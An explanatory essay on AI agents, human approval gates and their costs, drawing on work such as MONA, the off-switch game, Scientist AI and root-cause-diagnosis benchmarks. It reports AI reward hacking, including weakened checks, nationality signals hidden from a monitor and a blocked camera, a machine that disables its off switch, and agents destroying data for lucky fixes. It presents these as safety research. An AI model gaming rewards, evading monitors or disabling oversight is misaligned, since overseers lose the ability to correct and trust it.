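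Karnofsky's argument is stronger in the shop's case. Terraform's list of effects is roughly the fixed printing procedure he wanted, and it works because somebody knew in advance that destroying a database is worth listing. The list would not reveal that the agent had misdiagnosed the fault, and nobody has an equivalent list for a business strategy or a new drug.

Another difficulty is that a tool may recommend that it be allowed to act. *Tools want to become agents* (2014) argues that if someone asks a tool for the best plan using the resources they control, those resources include the AI, which may be uniquely effective, so the best plan may be to let it act. The shop's tool could truthfully report that outages would be shorter if it had the engineer's credentials.

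Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought a good deal about what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion, and how much they gain, but had not made much progress on stating it precisely. He did not claim that human approval is worthless.

### Would advisers lose to agents?

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tool AIs are unlikely to last even if they are safer. One reason is speed. If the AI takes 20 minutes to find a fault and the engineer takes 20 minutes to approve the repair, making the diagnosis instant would only halve the total time. In general, if people account for a share *h* of the time, improving the AI can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times faster. A company therefore gains more from removing the person as the AI improves.

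The person may also stop adding anything. Branwen describes this in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs. In his account, the human partners at first chose most of the moves, then picked among the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as misclicks. He expects users to check a tool less as they come to trust it, and to lose the skill needed to check it.

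His other argument is that agents learn better than tools. An agent can choose which data to gather and test its guesses by acting, and it can refrain when acting doesn't help, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. This is an argument against separating diagnosis from execution. An engineer who suspects that a service is leaking memory will often restart it to see whether the symptom goes away. If the shop's agent is only allowed to read, it can't run that test, and some of its diagnoses will be worse.

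Commercial experience so far supports Branwen, since AWS's agent went from read-only to making changes within a year. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion site to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, likewise says that AI companies build agents because it makes business sense. The evidence on learning is more mixed. Language models learned a great deal by predicting a fixed body of text, without acting on anything, but developers increasingly train them by trial and error on longer tasks.

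The argument from speed also applies much less to some approval gates than to others. If approval takes 20 minutes but only one repair in twenty includes an irreversible step, an agent that stops only for those steps adds an average delay of one minute per repair. Few shops would notice that delay, though high-frequency traders and armies would. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but thinks the pressure will always be there.

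### Scientist AI

Karnofsky removed an agent's last step and left its planner unchanged, but the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues want to change the planner. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they say that dangerous agency needs intelligence, means of acting on the world, and goals. Their proposed Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have very limited means of acting and no goals. It would explain data and estimate probabilities.

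One part of the system, the world model, proposes theories that could explain the data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. Another part, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over the theories:

*P*(harm | action, data) = Σ *P*(harm | action, theory) × *P*(theory | data)

Suppose the evidence makes it 90% likely that the shop's backup is intact and 10% likely that it failed. Deleting the old orders does no harm unless the backup failed, in which case the records are gone. Averaging over both theories puts the probability of harm at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 10%. A program that considered only the likelier theory would report no risk. Averaging matters most for irreversible steps, where one unlikely theory can account for all the harm.

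The same system can check the actions of an ordinary agent. Lu and Bengio (2026) describe such a design in *AI Safety*. An agent might propose a software patch, and the Scientist AI would predict how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new vulnerability. Fixed criteria then determine whether the patch goes ahead, needs further checks or human approval, or is withheld. In this form, the proposal no longer limits AI to advising, because an agent acts and the adviser automatically reviews its actions, passing some cases to a person.

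*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest version, which compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it abstains, and withholds the action when the ratio is too high. This deals with the earlier problem that waiting can also do damage. If deletion has a 10% chance of causing serious harm and waiting has a 1% chance, the odds of harm are 11 times as high with deletion. If waiting has a 9% chance, they are only about 1.1 times as high.

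Training never rewards this Predictor for the effects of its answers after deployment, so it should have no reason to distort them. It would also treat most text as evidence that somebody made a claim, not that the claim is true. If someone planted a log line saying that the owner has approved the deletion, the Predictor would treat it as "the log contains this sentence". Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, because a dangerous one would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions and nothing in training encourages that.

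The proof doesn't cover misuse or errors caused by too little data or computing power. If nobody gave the Predictor the backup logs, it could underestimate the risk of deletion. The 2026 paper also specifies what the step that sorts claims from facts must achieve, but gives no algorithm for it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, an outside comparison, notes that most safety-by-design approaches depart significantly from the standard way of training leading models. That makes Branwen's objection harder to answer, since a company would have to give up methods that work. Bengio and colleagues see global coordination as the only solution to competition between companies and countries, and they hope it will be easier if people can get many of the benefits of AI safely.

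Bengio and colleagues also concede in their 2025 paper that the risks of agency could return if someone asks the system for plans. A user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next, carrying out the answer and feeding back the result. They have in mind a program built to do this, but an engineer who approves every suggestion without reading it has the same effect.

### Putting approval inside the objective

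At an approval gate, a person reviews a plan that the AI has already chosen by its own criteria. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents, which would choose the action that their overseer would rate most highly after thinking it over at length. Christiano made approval itself the goal, whereas the off-switch game, a mathematical model of when an agent gains by letting a person stop it, treats the person's decision as information about the goal. An approval-directed agent has no separate aim that could bring it into conflict with the overseer, but it has a reason to make its actions look good.

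Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method and tested it. Their concern is reward hacking, where an AI earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding what it does, normally credits each action with the rewards that come later. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, credits an action only with its own immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be:

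- ordinary training: maximise *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ
- MONA, at each step *i*: maximise *r*ᵢ(immediate) + *r*ᵢ(approval)

The overseer makes the estimate without seeing the outcome. The overseer gives this approval during training to shape what the AI learns, so it does not replace human approval of irreversible changes once the AI is in use.

Suppose the shop trains an agent to free disk space. First the agent chooses the check that will confirm the old orders survived the clean-up. It can keep the full check, which looks for every order, or switch to a weak one that only confirms an archive folder exists. Then it either archives the orders, which is slow, or deletes them. An overseer scores the first step, and the second earns a reward for free space and speed if the check passes.

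| First step | Second step | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep full check | Archive | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Keep full check | Delete | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Use weak check | Archive | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Use weak check | Delete | 1 | 10 | 11 |

Ordinary training favours the last row, because the weak check leads to more reward later by hiding the deletion. At the first step, MONA compares only the scores for the two checks, 2 for the full check and 1 for the weak one, so the agent keeps the full check. Archiving then beats deletion by 6 to 0. The overseer did not have to foresee the trick, only to find no merit in a weaker check. But if the overseer had liked the weak check for its speed and given it a 3, the agent would have chosen it and then deleted the orders, even under MONA.

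Farquhar and colleagues ran three experiments, and MONA avoided the multi-step hack in all of them. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so it earned a high measured reward even though its code did badly on separate, better tests. Training with MONA lowered the measured reward but produced better code.

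In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then made decisions from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor did not detect this. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions. In the third experiment, a simple grid game, agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block a camera and collect a reward twice, but the MONA agent did not.

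The team also tried letting a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and basing approval on the outcome's score, but the hidden signals came back. So the overseer has to judge whether a step seems sensible rather than reward whatever turned out well.

These tests are small. The two with language models had only two steps each, and the researchers designed all three around a known trick. MONA also does not prevent a harmful action that earns its reward in a single step, as a deletion can. Farquhar and colleagues say that steps must be small enough for the overseer to evaluate, and that the method may reduce performance, because an agent will not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. They advised against using it on the systems available in January 2025, which they considered too weak to need it, but agents have become much more capable since.

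### Can the person judge the advice?

Each of these proposals relies on the judgement of the user who reads a plan, the overseer who scores a step or the people who set a threshold for harm. Advice is safe only if the person who acts on it can tell whether it is good. If an engineer would approve every harmful deletion an agent recommends, requiring approval delays the harm slightly but does not reduce it.

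Judging a plan is often easier than finding one. It took mathematicians and computer scientists decades to work out how to solve any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, but anyone can check a given solution by turning the cube. Farquhar and colleagues rely on this difference when they let an overseer score steps the overseer could not have planned.

An engineer can't check advice about an irreversible step by trying it out. If the agent advises a bigger volume, the engineer can enlarge it, see whether the checkout recovers, and go back if it doesn't. If the agent advises deleting the orders, the engineer has to judge beforehand whether the backup would restore and whether anyone will want the records. The engineer can check the backup with a test restore, which takes some hours, but can't tell from the screen whether anyone will want the records. Karnofsky himself warned that complex plans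 usually fail without feedback, and his remedy of inspecting, adjusting and repeating works best where mistakes are recoverable.

Separating advice from action helps even when the person approving changes has poor judgment, because the adviser still holds no credentials and the pause gives a colleague or a second program time to flag a problem. How much it helps depends on how often the AI proposes something harmful, how often people notice, and how much harm the delay causes. Definitions of a tool and proofs about a Predictor don't provide those numbers. Two engineers could agree on all the theory and still disagree about the shop's agent, because one expects reviewers to catch 90% of bad deletions and the other expects 10%.

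## Models of when an approval is worth its cost

The two engineers can settle much of their disagreement with arithmetic. Suppose the agent proposes a step that is harmful with probability *q*. A good step gains the shop *G*, and a harmful one loses it *L*. Without an approval gate, the agent carries out every step, and the average result is

(1 − *q*)·*G* − *q*·*L*

With a gate, a reviewer blocks a share *c* of the harmful proposals (the catch rate) but also a share *r* of the good ones (the wrong-block rate). Each review costs *K* in working time and delay, whatever the answer. The average result is now

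(1 − *q*)·(1 − *r*)·*G* − *q*·(1 − *c*)·*L* − *K*

Subtracting the first result from the second gives the value of the gate per proposal:

*q*·*c*·*L* − (1 − *q*)·*r*·*G* − *K*

This is the loss the reviewer prevents, minus the good work the reviewer blocks, minus the cost of the review.

### When a gate pays for itself

Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, and a reviewer catches half of the harmful ones but wrongly blocks 3% of the good ones. If a review costs $2 and a good proposal is worth $20, the average cost is about $2.60 per proposal, including the value lost when good ones are blocked. If a harmful proposal would destroy records worth $500,000, review prevents an average loss of $250 per proposal, for a net gain of about $247. If the harm would cost only $200 because somebody can undo it within an hour or two, review prevents an average loss of 10 cents per proposal, for a net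 loss of about $2.50.

The table gives the value of the gate for other catch rates, with the remaining numbers unchanged.

| Loss from a harmful step | Catch rate 90% | Catch rate 50% | Catch rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | −$2.42 | −$2.50 | −$2.58 |
| $5,000 | $1.90 | −$0.10 | −$2.10 |
| $500,000 | $447 | $247 | $47 |

An engineer who expects reviewers to catch 90% of bad deletions and one who expects 10% should both want a gate on the $500,000 step and no gate on the $200 step. Their estimates lead to different decisions only in the middle row. On the $500,000 step, the gate saves more than it costs even if the reviewer catches just one in 190 harmful proposals, so removing reviewers could be a mistake even if they miss most bad proposals.

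But a gate can reduce losses and still not make a step worth allowing. Without a gate, the shop loses an average of $480 per proposal if it lets the agent take the $500,000 step. With a reviewer who catches half of the harmful proposals, it still loses about $233 per proposal, so it would do better to forbid the step. With these numbers, the agent's deletions are worth allowing only if the reviewer catches more than about 96% of the harmful ones.

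The catch rate also depends on how many gates there are. Suppose the shop adds gates to restarts and other $200 steps, which happen 400 times for every deletion, and the extra approvals lower the catch rate from 50% to 30%. The gate on the deletion is then worth $147 instead of $247, and the 400 small gates together lose about $1,016. The size of this drop is invented, but any drop means that small gates cost more than the time they take, because they also make the gate on the deletion less valuable.

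A second reviewer, whether a person or a program, adds value only by catching errors the first one missed. A second review by a colleague who would catch half of the remaining bad deletions is worth another $125 per proposal before costs, but it is worth nothing if both reviewers would overlook the same damaged backup.

### Waiting in order to learn

The formula counts delay only as a loss, but delaying an irreversible step can also be useful, because people may learn something in the meantime that changes the decision. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced this idea to economics, and Claude Henry developed it in the same year. Their concern was land, since a government can build on a preserved valley later but can't get the valley back after building. Economists call the benefit of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD defines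 as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Suppose deleting the old orders now would save the shop $1,000 in storage, but there is a 5% chance that somebody will need them later, and not having them would then cost $10,000. Deleting them is worth $1,000 − 0.05 × $10,000 = $500 more on average than keeping them for good, so the shop should delete them under an ordinary cost-benefit calculation.

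Now suppose the shop can wait a month, paying $100 more for storage, and then find out whether anybody needs the orders. In 95% of cases nobody does, so the shop deletes them and saves $900. In the other 5% it keeps them and neither gains nor loses. The expected gain from waiting is 0.95 × $900 = $855, which is $355 more than the $500 expected gain from deleting now.

All of this advantage comes from what the shop learns. If the month revealed nothing, the shop would delete the records anyway and end up with an average of $400. Waiting would beat immediate deletion as long as the month revealed at least about 22% of the cases in which somebody needs the orders. If a proposal sits in an approval queue for a month while nobody asks the auditor or tests the backup, the shop bears the cost of waiting and learns nothing.

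Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not the development went ahead. Sometimes people learn only by acting. The shop could block access to the old orders for a week without deleting them, and see who complains. This reversible step produces the missing information, and may well do so faster than waiting. The archive with a thirty-day delay, mentioned earlier, gives the shop the same option.

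### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models approval from the perspective of a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth *U* to the person, which may be negative, and switching off is worth zero. The robot has only a probability distribution over *U*.

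A rational person allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. If the robot waits, the bad cases therefore count as zero, and replacing negative numbers by zero can only raise an average:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better of the robot's other two choices. For the deletion, *U* is $1,000 with a probability of 95% and −$9,000 with a probability of 5%. Acting at once is worth $500 on average, and deferring to a person who knows whether the records are needed is worth $950. However confident the robot is, deferring is never worth less than the better of the other two choices, and it is worth the same if the robot is already certain whether the action is good.

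The result weakens when the person makes mistakes. If the person catches a share *c* of bad deletions and wrongly blocks a share *r* of good ones, the robot's gain from deferring instead of acting is

0.05 × *c* × $9,000 − 0.95 × *r* × $1,000 = $450·*c* − $950·*r*

This is the gate formula without the cost of the review. A person who decides by tossing a coin has *c* = *r* = 0.5, which makes deferring $250 worse than acting. A person who approves everything has *c* = *r* = 0, so the gain from deferring is zero.

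Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general version for a robot whose belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from deferring = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × (probability of a correction)

The slope measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises, so it is high for someone who can tell good actions from bad ones. A correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. If corrections were unrelated to the action's value, the robot would lose the second term on average, and the person's judgement has to make up for that loss. The robot therefore has most reason to defer when it is unsure and the person is discerning. In an example of the opposite case, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

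Later work reaches similar conclusions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if the person is not fully rational, a machine that is certain about the person's preferences will disable its off switch. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for the machine to defer to the person, though not always sufficient. However, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a machine that is too unsure keeps asking and is not much use.

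The formal model of mistakes assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake, which overstates how reliable inattentive reviewers are. With the person's imprecision set to a typical $100, the model predicts that they would allow a step that loses $50 about 38% of the time and one that loses $9,000 practically never. This fits a reviewer who examines every proposal and has trouble only with close calls, but an engineer who clicks "approve" during a phone call is as likely to miss the $9,000 loss as the $50 one.

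"The Off-Switch Game" also acknowledges that the person is the robot's only source of information in its model. If there were others, the robot might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide. Nobody has built the shop's agent to maximise the shop's welfare under carefully measured uncertainty. Withholding credentials makes the agent wait whether or not it would gain by waiting, which seems safer for now.

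### Formal and real authority

Deferring to a person helps in the off-switch game because the person has information the robot lacks. But approvers often have less information than the agent, which has just read ten thousand log lines. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) analyses this situation in companies, where a board may approve whatever the managers suggest. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

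In their model, a superior and a subordinate can each spend effort to find out which project is best, and the subordinate recommends one. If the superior is informed, she chooses the project she prefers. If she is uninformed, she approves the recommendation, because overruling it would mean choosing blindly and she might pick something worse. The subordinate then has real authority, although the superior could have said no.

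How much effort should the superior spend? Let *B* be the value to her of the best project, *e* the chance that the subordinate is informed, and *α* the share of *B* that she receives from the subordinate's favourite project. Being informed gains her

(1 − *α*·*e*)·*B*

With *B* = $1,000, *α* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.5, knowing the facts is worth $600 to the superior. If the subordinate improves until both *α* and *e* are 0.95, it is worth only about $98. A busy, sensible superior will then check much less. Aghion and Tirole find that approval without scrutiny also becomes more likely when she has many subordinates or the decision is urgent. Adding approvers can also reduce scrutiny, because each receives only part of the benefit of checking and may leave the work to the others.

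The superior in this model approves blindly because the subordinate's recommendation is never worse for her than doing nothing, but an irreversible change can be worse. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole add a project that would harm her, and suppose that the subordinate can provide evidence she can verify. She can then refuse to approve anything until evidence rules out the harmful project. The shop's engineer may not know whether deletion is the best remedy, but can still insist on the result of a test restore. This seems to require only a rule about what a proposal must contain, and it gives an ill-informed approver some real power.

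The same paper also covers review after the fact. The subordinate acts without asking, and the superior can stop the project later. Stopping it causes some loss, so she does so only if the project is bad enough. This works if the loss from reversing the project is smaller than the damage it would do. It doesn't work for deleting the only copy of a file, because that can't be reversed.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the model to an organisation that has both an AI and a human employee. The AI finds the best option for the organisation with probability *E*, at no effort. The employee has to work to find out anything, and chooses how hard to work. With a simple cost of effort, the employee's effort is:

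- 1 − *E*, if the AI has the final say;
- 1 − *β*·*E*, if the employee has the final say, where *β* is how well the AI's choice suits the employee, from just above 0 to 1.

If the AI succeeds 90% of the time and its choices suit the employee only half as well as the employee's own, the employee's effort is 0.55 with the final say and 0.10 without it. If the AI's choices suit the employee perfectly, effort is 0.10 either way. An approval gate gives the engineer the final say, but an engineer who is happy with what the agent proposes has little reason to use it. Athey and colleagues warn of people who "fall asleep at the wheel".

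A mediocre AI can therefore be worse than none. Suppose the employee shares the organisation's interests exactly and the AI has the final say. In the same simple version, the organisation gets the full value *B* with no AI, because the employee works hard, but only 0.75 *B* with an AI that is right half the time. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may prefer to limit the AI's reliability so that people keep working. Doing that for deletions would be reckless, because each additional error may cost $500,000. The argument is also only about incentives and includes no data on how real employees behave. Still, it is a reason to expect *c* to fall as *q* falls.

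### How much of the outcome the person determines

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of real authority. It uses entropy, *H*, which expresses in bits how uncertain an outcome is. If *Z* is what finally happens and *Y* is everything the machine observed, concluded and recommended, the human share of the outcome is

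*H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once you know what the machine did. The share is 0 if the engineer always follows the machine, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the machine has no influence.

Suppose the agent marks half of the shop's old files "delete" and half "keep", and the engineer makes the final decision on each. The outcome has an entropy of 1 bit. If the engineer overrules 1% of the "delete" marks and 1% of the "keep" marks, the human share is about 8%. If the engineer overrules 10% of each, the share is about 47%.

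Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simulated weapon system that sorts objects into targets and non-targets and leaves the final decision to an operator. They assumed a rational operator who knows how good the machine is and has separate information. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, the human share fell below 20%, and at three times as good it was close to zero. When the machine and the operator were equally good, the share was 40–60% if both were accurate and 60–80% if both were poor. It made no difference whether the operator had to approve each attack or only had the chance to stop it, though the model leaves out time pressure.

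They conclude that requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, since the person may carry the blame for outcomes they hardly influence. The warning is fair and holds even for an ideal operator. But a high share isn't necessarily good, since an engineer who ignores the agent and tosses a coin for every file has a share of 100%. We can use the measure to identify a reviewer who adds nothing, but we need *c* and *r* to tell whether a reviewer who adds something is helping.

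### When waiting is the irreversible choice

When a fighter aircraft is diving towards the ground, refusing or postponing a step is fatal, whereas it was the safe choice in the cases discussed so far. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the US Air Force tests aircraft, 34 F-16s flew into the ground between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people. In such crashes the aircraft works properly, but the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious.

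Earlier systems warned the pilot, which is roughly the second place for the line, where the machine recommends and the person executes. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that warnings were not enough because false alarms made pilots trust them less, pilots could misread them or respond wrongly, and an unconscious pilot could not respond at all.

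The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service since 2014, compares an aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system itself rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb and then hands control back. In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes how it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a tight turn in 2016. The instructor repeatedly told the student over the radio to recover, to no effect, and the system took over less than four seconds before the aircraft would have hit the ground.

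If silence counts as a refusal, an approval step here would have blocked every good recovery, because an unconscious pilot can't answer. In the gate formula, *r* is then 1. *G*, the value of the good action, is a pilot's life and an aircraft. The harm the gate might prevent by stopping a needless climb is tiny in comparison.

Pilots keep a veto, since they can override the system or switch it off. The designers therefore had to make sure that pilots would leave it on. They ranked three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid a collision. Avoiding a collision comes last because pilots would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting low-level flying. To find out when a recovery would annoy pilots, the developers had them fly towards terrain and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The system begins its recovery later than that but early enough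 to clear the ground. A conscious pilot thus has nearly all the available time to act, and the system takes over only when waiting any longer would be irreversible.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system, which the company helped develop, with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the Air Force's count as 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Aviation Week (2026) reports that the US Navy is about to install the system too.

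The F-16 example does not justify letting agents in general act without asking. The aircraft's computer has an unusually easy diagnosis to make, because a path and a map are enough to predict a crash. It uses one familiar manoeuvre, and a needless climb does little lasting harm. People also approved that manoeuvre years in advance, and Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. When there is no time to ask, people can approve the rule that triggers an action instead of approving each action.

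The shop would face a milder version of the problem if its broken checkout lost $50 a minute. Leaving out the cost of delay, the gate on the $500,000 deletion is worth about $249, so it would lose money if the engineer took more than five minutes to answer. That would favor letting the agent delete the orders at night if it had no other option, but it can enlarge the volume without asking, which gets the checkout working again, and leave the deletion until morning. A reversible stopgap often removes the cost of waiting, so designers should look for one before they remove a gate.

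Sometimes acting and waiting are both irreversible. A clot-dissolving drug may save a stroke patient's brain tissue or cause a fatal bleed, and the effects of giving it or delaying it can't be undone. *K* then has to include the harm done during each minute of review, so a faster review may be worth more than a slightly better one.

### What has to be measured

To use these models, an organisation needs the six quantities in the gate formula separately for each kind of step, because an average across restarts and deletions would not be accurate for either. It also needs to know how much it would learn by waiting and how the catch rate changes with the number of requests.

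*K* and *G* are the easiest to estimate. The software can record how long each review took, and the shop knows roughly what an hour of downtime costs. *L* is harder, because the worst losses are rare and nobody knows what they cost until they happen. But a rough figure is often enough. In the example with a 50% catch rate, the gate is worth its cost whenever *L* is above about $5,200, so it doesn't matter much whether the true figure is $300,000 or $700,000.

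The shop can estimate *q* by testing the agent, but estimating a small *q* takes many tests. If 3,000 proposals in a row turn out to be harmless, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 is harmful. Someone also has to check whether each proposal was really harmless, because a reviewer's approval doesn't show that. Estimating the wrong-block rate *r* requires the same kind of check on proposals that reviewers refused.

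The catch rate, *c*, is the hardest to learn from ordinary use. To estimate it to within ten percentage points, the shop needs about 100 harmful proposals. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, the shop would have to review about 100,000 proposals and find out afterwards which were harmful. It is far quicker to plant known harmful proposals, as experiments do, and count how many the reviewers stop.

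The approval rate, which most organisations already have, is almost no help in judging whether reviewers catch harmful proposals. In the example, a reviewer who catches half of the harmful proposals approves 96.95% of all requests, while one who catches none but blocks the same number of good proposals approves 97.00%. Aghion and Tirole add that subordinates stop proposing what they expect their superior to refuse. An agent that has learned which proposals engineers reject could therefore have a very high approval rate even if the engineers reviewed every proposal carefully.

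## Tests of the AI's diagnoses and of automatic checks on its actions

Whether an approval gate is worthwhile depends partly on *q*, the share of the AI's proposals that are harmful. Researchers have begun to measure factors that affect *q*, including how often an AI finds the true cause of a failure and how often it destroys something while trying to help. The best models now name the faulty component in nearly nine out of ten recorded failures when each failure has a clear cause that shows in the data. Agents have done much worse in tests with unfamiliar or overlapping failures, and some right answers come without a sound explanation.

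### Diagnosing recorded failures

Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) tests AI agents on 335 failures from three business software systems, with more than 68 gigabytes of logs and measurements. When Microsoft released it that January, the best agent correctly identified the cause of 11% of the failures.

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) is a newer test with 59 tasks. In each, the AI gets a snapshot of a broken online service that runs on Kubernetes, widely used software for managing a service's many parts. The AI searches the alerts, logs and configuration, then lists the components that caused the failure. In one task, customers see errors on the website. The alerts show when the problem began, the logs place it in the website's front end, and the configuration contains a network rule that blocks the front end's traffic. The correct answer is the name of that rule.

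An AI that misses any true cause scores zero for the attempt. If it finds them all, its score is

number of true causes / number of components it named

Naming the network rule and two components that were not at fault would therefore earn a third of a point. The penalty is sensible because an engineer given three possible causes may repair the wrong one. The best model scored 47% when the test appeared in May 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, has since reached 56.2% on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*.

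Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*. They took 90 failures from eight public datasets and counted an answer as right if the first component the AI named was a true cause. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, were right in about 87% of cases when run through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Random guessing would be right in 5.5% of cases, and the best statistical method without a language model was right in 39%.

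Better models probably explain part of the gap between 56% and 87%, but the second test is also easier. It doesn't penalize naming extra suspects, and nearly every case has only one cause. Bi and colleagues screened 542 failures and rejected 194, including some with several faults at once and some where they found no trace of the fault in the data. Rejecting these cases makes the test fairer, but the shop has to deal with an outage even when the evidence is poor.

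Naming the faulty component is also only part of a diagnosis. An AI that named the shop's faulty program would get full marks even if it failed to detect that the program was writing the same log line a thousand times a second.

In one of the 90 cases, the service that tracks stock in a demonstration shop had become unreachable. It reported no errors because requests no longer reached it, while the shopping cart's errors rose sharply and its log filled with refused connections. Agents that could choose what to read found those log lines and correctly identified the stock service as the cause. An agent with a fixed procedure never read the logs and wrongly identified the cart.

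Across all 90 cases, three mid-priced models averaged 65–77% in setups that left the reasoning to the model, and 16–53% in agents that partly prescribed the steps of the investigation. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that the prescribed steps caused the difference. Still, the result supports letting a diagnosing agent choose what to investigate.

GPT-6.1 Sol attempted each case three times, and in 7–8% of cases it was right in some attempts and wrong in others. An engineer could repeat the diagnosis before an irreversible step and treat differing answers as a warning, although this won't catch a mistake the model makes every time.

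All these tests reuse a few public systems, several of them demonstration shops, which the models may have seen in training. Bi and colleagues had to instruct Codex not to try to identify the dataset. Some older datasets are also too easy. According to *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025), the faulty service showed the most prominent symptom in most of their cases, so simple correlation could find it. Easy cases can't explain all of the 87%, since the statistical methods did much worse on the same cases. But Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) warn in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* that an average can hide large differences between systems. The shop would learn more from testing the agent on twenty of its own past outages.

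### Repairs that work despite a wrong diagnosis

A snapshot of a system can't show whether a repair works, so *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on live systems with 90 planted problems. The agent writes a diagnosis and then attempts a repair. A language model marks the diagnosis using nine yes-or-no questions about where the failure began, what exactly was wrong and how far it spread. A pass requires at least seven ninths of the marks. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model's marking agreed with a human expert's 95% of the time.

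The agents, running on models from early 2026, diagnosed between 38% and 73% of the problems correctly. Small unrelated disturbances lowered the rate for every agent, because they tended to treat the first anomaly they found as the cause. On 13 problems unlike those in earlier benchmarks, Claude Code got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 28% of runs, compared with 61% on problems taken from those benchmarks. One of the 13 was a disk that occasionally failed to return data. The agents blamed the application and never proposed checking the disk. Thirteen problems is a very small sample, though, and Claude Code did better on them with the disturbances (49%) than without, probably by chance.

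The repair worked 68–89% of the time when the diagnosis was right, depending on the agent and the disturbances, and still worked 22–62% of the time when it was wrong. Some agents noticed that the failure persisted and revised their theory, while others matched the symptom to a familiar remedy without understanding the cause. Clark and colleagues note that in the original ITBench, a program that simply kept restarting components could "solve" 8 of the 18 repair problems without fixing the defect.

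Lucky successes matter a great deal when a step is irreversible. If the shop's agent deleted the old orders, the checkout would work again and a simple test would record a successful repair, but the runaway log would soon refill the disk. A team that judges its agent by whether service came back could grow more confident in an agent that needlessly destroys data.

Other tests have found the same weakness. *DataTrace* (2026) cites OpenRCA 2.0, the successor to Microsoft's test, in which a large share of the correct answers lacked adequate supporting evidence. It also cites a study of coding agents in which 0.5–23.2% of successful runs, depending on the model, reached a correct fix through chaotic or unverified steps.

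### Several failures at once

The hardest of these tests, *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), planted about sixty faults in an hour, with around six active at any time, and called the agent every two minutes to deal with them. For each fault, an agent earned a third of a point for linking it to the right alerts, another third for then locating the cause, and the last third for repairing it in time. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and a set of fixed rules without any language model came second. None of the ten repaired more than 2.4% of the faults before they ended by themselves.

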